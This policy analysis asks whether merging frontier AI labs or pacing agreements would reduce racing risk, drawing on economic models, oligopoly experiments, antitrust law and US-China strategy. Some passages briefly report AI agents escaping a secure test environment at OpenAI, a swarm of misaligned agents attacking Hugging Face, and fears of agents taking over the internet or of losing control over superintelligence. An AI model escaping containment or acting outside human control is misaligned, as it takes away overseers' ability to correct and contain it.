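*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result about the number of developers. In its model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology more competitive. If any developer's restrictions are looser than some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the least careful developer sets the risk for all. With N developers, slightly loosening restrictions raises a developer's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N². This fraction is zero for one developer, 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five. It falls beyond two developers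 because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals.

In Polborn's model, having a single developer is safest and having two is most dangerous. Merging five developers into two would therefore increase the danger, unless those two then merged as well.

The result depends on how much the developers want to win. Polborn scores a catastrophe as −1, losing safely as 0 and winning as π. It follows from his equilibrium condition that two developers are under more pressure to be reckless than three only if π is below 1, which corresponds to an enmity below one half in the 2013 model. At π = 10, the pressure is greater with three, four or five developers than with two. So if developers see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, having fewer of them is safer in both models.

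In Polborn's model, how much restraint the group can sustain depends only on the developer that most wants to win. Buying out that developer would help more than merging two cautious ones. But the model also always has an equilibrium in which every developer is completely reckless, because one developer's caution achieves nothing if another takes every risk.

A later model, in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), more clearly supports having fewer developers. Firms in the model divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether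 or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster when the number of developers is below the critical number, and raises it when the number is above. A government that wanted to use this result would limit the number of developers before giving them more compute. To do so, it would need to know the critical number, which nobody has measured.

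### How much one merger would buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the question with a numerical model. In it, labs pass through a dangerous "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research but also prolongs exposure to dangerous AI models.

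A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the cost of waiting, set at 0.25% a month, and κ is how much an early finish improves a lab's chance of winning the market. π is now the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second grows with N because each lab has more rivals from which it could take the winner's share.

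| Labs | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Going from two to one lowers it by another 47 points, because the remaining lab has no competitors. A binding rule that sets the same research share for every lab lowers the risk as much as a complete merger, whether there are two labs or five.

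Reducing the risk to 6% requires almost six years with hardly any compute going to capability research, which would be very hard to sustain politically. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%, only slightly lower than with two labs racing under no rule.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Gan also assumes that each lab keeps its own compute when others leave, and that an extra lab adds no danger unless it makes the labs go faster. If every lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each extra lab in the cases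 he calculates, from one lab to five.

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a risky AI system now or test it privately first. An early release wins customers but shows the rival whether the technology is safe. If private testing isn't very informative and the two systems are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. In that case, a merged firm would release sooner than the separate firms. But the model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system with no further harm, which fits a faulty product better than an AI that escapes human control.

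### What people do in experimental markets

Economists have studied restraint among small groups of rivals since at least the 1960s, mostly in experimental markets. In the standard design, named after Cournot, each participant runs a firm and chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Together the firms earn most if they all hold back, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back.

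In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran such markets with two to five firms in a common framework and reviewed earlier experiments. The middle column below gives a separate calculation of why the number of firms might matter. It assumes that the price is 100 minus total output, production is free, and one firm cheats while the others keep to an agreement that maximises joint profit. With n firms, the cheating firm earns (n + 1)²/(4n) times its agreed profit.

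| Firms | One-time profit from cheating, as a multiple of the agreed profit | What Huck and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.13 | Some collusion |
| Three | 1.33 | Output around the Nash level, meaning little or no restraint |
| Four | 1.56 | No collusion, and output usually at or above the Nash level |
| Five | 1.80 | Same as with four |

Some of the larger markets came close to perfect competition. More practice doesn't seem to change this much. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became collusive, but no group of four did so permanently, and average output in these larger groups stayed above the Nash level throughout.

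The effect also appears when firms set prices instead of quantities. *24*, a pricing experiment, compared markets with two, three and four identical firms and found that collusion and average prices fell as the number of firms rose. The evidence is less clear for experienced decision-makers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a 2014 study in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when participants couldn't talk to each other, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers, who are probably more like the people running AI labs than students are.

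Talking makes a large difference to collusion. Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared price-setting markets of several sizes with and without communication. Firms that could talk made higher profits at every market size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. The firms also kept colluding successfully after they could no longer talk. In Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, groups of two, four and six chose quantities, and some could exchange non-binding written messages. Without talking, pairs colluded more easily than larger groups, so they had less to gain from an explicit agreement.

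This evidence suggests that without any communication, five AI developers would probably need to become two before they would restrain themselves. But if they can discuss a slowdown openly, as several lab leaders began to do in September 2026, five may be able to slow down without merging.

### Where AI differs from these markets

The firms in the laboratory experiments restricted output to make money and faced no risk of disaster. AI developers have an extra reason for restraint because they share a danger, so the experiments may underestimate how likely they are to slow down. The other main differences between the experiments and AI development make restraint harder.

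AI developers have very unequal resources. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, so cutting both labs' compute by the same percentage would preserve OpenAI's lead, while capping both at the same amount would remove it. A lab that is behind may reject both options.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), people played two rival companies in a race of unknown length. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 and had a cost. An unsafe choice moved it forward by 1.5 but raised its risk of a setback. The company in front at the end won a prize. Players responded to what their rival had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If AI companies behave the same way, a merger that puts one far ahead could make the others more reckless.

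*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but the players are language models, so it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a change in the number of companies.

Developers can also hide their progress. In a market, extra output soon lowers the price, but a lab can work on an AI model for months before anyone outside sees it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why this matters. In its economic model, two firms can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

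Whether the firms slow down depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, at least when firms respond only to current positions. Between these limits, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Two selfish firms can therefore slow down without a merger or a regulator if racing is dangerous enough.

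Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm can hide its newest model for a time L. A firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, the slowdown holds only if L is short enough.

This is the opposite of the 2013 result, in which knowing more made the race riskier. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond later, so they can use information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating, so information deters it. Real labs adjust their plans constantly, so the newer result is the better guide for most of the race. The older one may fit the final months, when it might be too late to respond.

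Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. But he notes that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

The first lab to reach AGI may also be able to shut out the others, leaving them no chance to recover or retaliate. In an experimental market, by contrast, a firm that loses customers can win them back in the next round, and the threat of retaliation keeps its rivals cooperating. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of finishing early (κ) lowers the risk with three labs from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one lab would. A government could try to reduce that advantage without a merger, for example by guaranteeing the losing labs access to the winner's models.

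### A national merger leaves foreign rivals

Suppose four of the five teams in the 2013 model are American and the fifth is foreign. Every team's capability is known, and the foreign team is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth. If the four American teams merge and keep the capability of the strongest among them, average safety rises from 17% to 37%. If the foreign team also joins, there is no race and safety is 100%.

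The effect varies widely around this average, depending on the foreign team's original rank. If the team was last, the merger raises safety to 67%. If it was first or second, the merger doesn't change safety, because the gap between the top two stays the same.

Differences in enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another, make this worse. The 2013 model gives all teams the same enmity, but an American lab might mind losing to a domestic competitor much less than a foreign government would mind losing to America. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of a domestic rival whose enmity is 0.4, and 0.5 ahead of a foreign rival whose enmity is 1. Either rival alone would limit the leader's safety to 0.5 (the lead divided by the rival's enmity), so merging with the domestic rival would not let the leader be any more careful.

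Even a merged project with a long lead might not use it to slow down. Forethought points out that if the US government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial time could be politically harder.

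## Can rivals slow down together without merging?

Slowing AI development requires a merger only if separate labs can't agree to slow down. In the market experiments, small groups of rivals held back more easily when they could talk. In 2026 the heads of the leading labs began talking publicly about pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting development.

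### What the labs proposed

By June, Anthropic had said in an essay on recursive self-improvement that it expected to slow down or pause for a while if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, which could not bind their employers, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

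Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He now thought that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the danger. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do, and he worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps.

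| Step | What Amodei proposed | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check each lab's safety practices | Under way at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreements with four groups |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies agree safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Three labs are planning a standards body, with no joint speed limit announced |
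| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would act without waiting for Congress or the regulators to exempt it from antitrust law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei's call, although Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind and could not commit the lab.

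The White House then issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If so, the Accord puts political pressure on the labs but doesn't force any of them to slow down.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and other rules would control the pace of frontier development more generally. One suggestion is that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

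Such a wait would slow development proportionally more when the cycle is shorter. If a lab needs 150 days to produce each generation of models, a 75-day wait cuts its pace by a third. If automated research has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace by about 70%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

### What they did

There is little sign so far that anyone has slowed down because of an agreement. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI said in late September that it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. That pause was one company's response to its own accident.

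Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following its own proposed framework, and hopes to formalise them. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment describes Anthropic only a month after Amodei's call, so it can't show that pacing has failed, but it does show how much faster the company's models were improving when the labs began discussing a slowdown.

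### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under it. Rivals may also behave alike without breaking the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. But an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down, so if one lab publicly offers to slow down and another publicly accepts, that might be enough.

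A court would then ask what the companies had agreed to limit. When competitors agree to produce less, customers have less choice and usually pay more. Courts ordinarily treat such agreements as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might treat it as illegal per se too.

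Slower progress less obviously limits output, because the labs could serve as many customers as before, but those customers would get a worse product for their money than competition would have given them. The Justice Department made a similar argument in 1969, when it sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

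If a court did not apply the per se rule, it would use the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Safety might still not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and judges could not decide that some industry was too dangerous for it.

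Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. The labs could also try to defend shared safety tests as good for competition, since tests help buyers compare products. That argument is much weaker for an agreement to limit the pace of development.

The legal risk also depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a fix. The first three rows below are versions of this idea, with legal risks taken from Felstead's analysis. The last column gives a rough judgement of how well each design would hold.

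| Design | Legal risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Poorly, since any lab can carry on |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops the others | Fairly well, if the auditor has good access |
| The labs sign a pact with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se | Well, if it has inspections and penalties |
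| Congress requires the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Well, if the government enforces it |

A pact between the labs needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties to work, but these are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

A merger would remove this problem, because antitrust limits on agreements between competitors don't apply within a single company. The authorities would have to allow the merger first, but the merged company could then slow down as much as it liked. So antitrust law, which is supposed to prevent concentration, gives labs that want to slow down a reason to merge.

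### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this made the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

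The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs argue that this shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without a waiver proves intent.

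As Stan points out, the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs may not need to allege this after the engineers' case. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even by competitors who would profit from the result.

On the public evidence, the case looks difficult to win. A company can support a slowdown without agreeing on one with its rivals, and the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They would also have to show that the models improved more slowly than they would have without an agreement, but METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving faster. A later plaintiff would have a much easier case against a pact that set a fixed limit on the speed of development and had inspectors confirm that everyone obeyed it.

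The damages could be large. Suppose that ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and that a slowdown costs them a tenth of that value. Their loss would be $240 million, or $720 million once trebled. Companies of this size could probably pay that, so an injunction against working together might harm a pact more than the damages would.

The case was still at an early stage on 3 October, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. No court had certified a class, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers.

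### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption think legal uncertainty stops useful cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the activities labs might avoid. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

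An article in Lawfare suggests a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from prosecution or lawsuits. Congress could model it on the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. A close copy would let labs warn each other about escaped agents or dangerous capabilities. It probably wouldn't cover an agreement to limit the speed of development, because the cybersecurity exemption is for sharing information, not restricting products.

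Earlier in 2026, senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, so it has some support in both parties. But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep out new competitors and the exemption would make this worse (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's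 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests his view is widely shared in the administration. Law360 also describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks regards the frontier as a duopoly of those two companies. He argues that making safe products is their basic responsibility and doesn't justify relief from antitrust or liability law, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*.

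Sacks is right that a lab needs nobody's permission to slow down alone, but Anthropic has pointed out that doing so mostly changes which lab is ahead. Two labs that watched each other closely might be able to slow down together without an agreement, as can happen in some formal models, but each would have to see quickly if the other sped up. Product liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can afford to pay, which would be far less than the damage from a global catastrophe.

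Some critics on the other side of the political divide are just as suspicious. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They want to structure the labs' safety talks differently until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

Antitrust specialists are less divided than the politicians. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them in November whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Nearly all opposed a congressional exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law was adequate but agency guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to be safe, so the government should regulate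 them in advance.

The specialists disagreed about how existing law would work. Some trusted the rule of reason to separate honest safety cooperation from collusion. One objected that agencies would then have to weigh lost competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and which could later let in other political goals. That specialist preferred agency guidance to legislation because guidance is easier to change.

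The guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would remove the threat of a Justice Department suit, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. The Justice Department and the FTC have also opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but those guidelines would not stop state or private suits either.

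The labs already have some legal options. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act might even cover a slowdown, but this president's officials seem unlikely to recommend one.

A law that set the limits itself would be much safer for the companies. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would impose a duty of care rather than limit the pace of development, but each lab would owe that duty to the government, so the labs would not need to agree on anything with each other. Amodei's November outline takes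 the same approach further. It would address Ferguson's complaint about the antitrust exemption, but not his complaint that regulation protects established companies. Sacks has called the November plan "regulatory capture".

### Who checks

A lab that slows down while a rival secretly carries on may lose the race, so a pact requires inspection. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models, and would report incidents and broken promises. This access matters for a speed limit because an outsider who tests only released models can't tell when a lab began using an unreleased one for research.

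Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had this kind of access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

The reason is plausible, and it shows how hard it is to verify a pact in public. The details that prove how fast a lab is moving may also help its rivals move faster. Rivals therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

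Trust might be enough if the same evaluator worked inside every member. METR is also one of the four groups that OpenAI has agreed to admit, so it could in principle compare the two companies without passing secrets between them. But OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, and they can't confirm that the company is keeping a promise if the relevant work falls outside that scope. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Both companies admitted the evaluators voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave.

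The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could make the rules more uniform. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The authority is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies originally wanted federal oversight. By late September they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

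Without government oversight, the Authority would be much weaker than FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. An AI lab could decline to join the Authority, or leave when a rule became expensive. SEC supervision is also one reason courts have let financial self-regulators restrict their members without breaking antitrust law. The Authority could probably publish safety tests without such supervision, but telling its members how fast to develop AI would look much more like the agreement alleged in *Buist*.

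### Labs outside the pact

The three companies planning the Authority had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. That is nearly three-quarters of what the five best-equipped developers had, but only about 28% of the world's AI compute. Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese labs are not among the planners, although Musk backed the September call and SpaceXAI is a defendant in *Buist*.

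Members of a pact can hold back only while they lead the best outsider, however honest they are with each other. A merger of the same three companies would have the same limit, but it would have some advantages over a pact. Its managers could find out what each team was doing without outside evaluators, and no member could leave.

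## Does consolidation calm or provoke rival states?

A merged American project could slow down only while it stayed ahead of China, so its value depends heavily on how Beijing reacts. Supporters expect pooled compute to lengthen the lead, while critics expect China to respond by merging its own labs, or by stealing from the project or sabotaging it.

### What a merger does to the lead

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought consider how consolidation could either calm or provoke rival states. Speeding up American AI could reduce racing, because a country with a big enough lead can go slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable.

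But a merger might not produce that lead. China could merge its labs too, perhaps faster and more efficiently, while the American project lost time to bureaucracy and produced fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. And even with a longer lead, a government that had promised to beat China might find it hard to pause.

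Some made-up figures show how these effects combine. The US starts eight months ahead, with a 30% chance that China steals its best model and wipes out the lead, so the expected lead is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 months. A merger adds six months through pooled compute, but reorganising takes away two and China's own merger another three, which leaves a nine-month lead before accounting for theft. If the risk of theft stays at 30%, the expected lead is 6.3 months, only slightly longer than before. It rises to 8.1 months if tighter security cuts the risk to 10%, and falls to 4.5 if Chinese spies try harder and the risk reaches 50%.

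China may have more to gain from merging its AI developers than the US does. Epoch AI estimates that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI alone and about a third as many as the five best-equipped American developers together. If China's six leading firms split these equally, OpenAI would have about five times as many as each of them. If the leading developers in each country merged, the American advantage would be only three to one. This comparison is rough, because the Chinese firms' real shares are not equal and many of the chips belong to other companies.

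A three-to-one advantage is still large. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China may lack the chips to keep up, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.

### China has not merged its labs

So far, China has no single project for the United States to match. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among Chinese AI companies. Three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have also started building their own models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism". The government could presumably push the companies to merge if it felt threatened enough.

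China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and say China doesn't talk or act in public as if it wanted to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Public behaviour is imperfect evidence of secret plans, but the data centres needed for a serious attempt would be hard to hide.

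Chinese officials have said that AI needs risk controls, but they have objected to American attempts to hold China back. Amodei's September essay on slowing down also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. Beijing dismissed the proposal, according to the headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the head of China's state security ministry had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

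That weekend, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If an American company's essay provoked this response from Beijing, a state project openly aimed at winning would probably provoke a stronger one.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It says that people who favour racing must believe both that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack before the project finished.

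Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace and the US gains no lead. If they can't, China may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the US might avoid a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the US has no reason to race either.
- The US hides how far it has got. This is unlikely to work, because a rival can monitor the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers.
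- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But this requires a very close race, which leaves no time to spend on safety.

The last of these is awkward for supporters of a merger, because the long lead they want would convince China that it was losing.

If the same beliefs are right, losing control of the AI would also be more dangerous, because it could defeat any army. It would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of everything else, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

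Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did.) Score mutual restraint as 10 for each state, mutual racing as 1, racing alone as 2 and holding back alone as 0. Their printed table swaps the last two scores, which would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that was racing, so this is presumably a slip. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth

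2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p,

so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9. On these scores, inspection can be very unreliable and still be good enough.

The result depends mostly on the scores, though. In another of their examples, the US is 90% sure that it could control superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. The US then faces a 10% chance of disaster if it builds and 20% if it holds back, so it builds. Inspection would have to cut that 20% to below 10% for the US to hold back.

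Someone who doubts that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage can escape the trap, but loses the main reason to race. Aschenbrenner can't escape so easily, because he believes both that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that the US should race to build it. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume China would let the US finish, and would then either accept American terms or lose its government without unacceptable harm.

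### Would China sabotage the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts how China would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI. It describes a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, a large fraction of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could see the compound and missiles could reach it. China would start by spying, and then might use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage training runs, as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems would come next, and missile strikes only if all else failed. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers could still get in.

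*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state openly bids for an AI monopoly because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. The paper argues that MAIM already describes relations between the US and China, and recommends that the two governments make it safer by agreeing which acts would provoke which response.

In this account, a bid for dominance provokes sabotage, whoever makes it. The clearest warning sign would be AI research that runs without people, and five private American labs could alarm China by doing this, just as one national lab could. Merging the labs would increase the risk of sabotage mainly by making the aim obvious and putting the targets in one place.

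Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know when to strike, because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If both governments adopted the policy, each would become almost paranoid about the other, and a mistake could start a war. He proposes that they promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they spread out and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

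Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly where the line is, and nobody has tested it by shutting down the power grid. In their view, most of the dangers that critics blame on MAIM come from the race itself. But rivals still need to see each other's AI development, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

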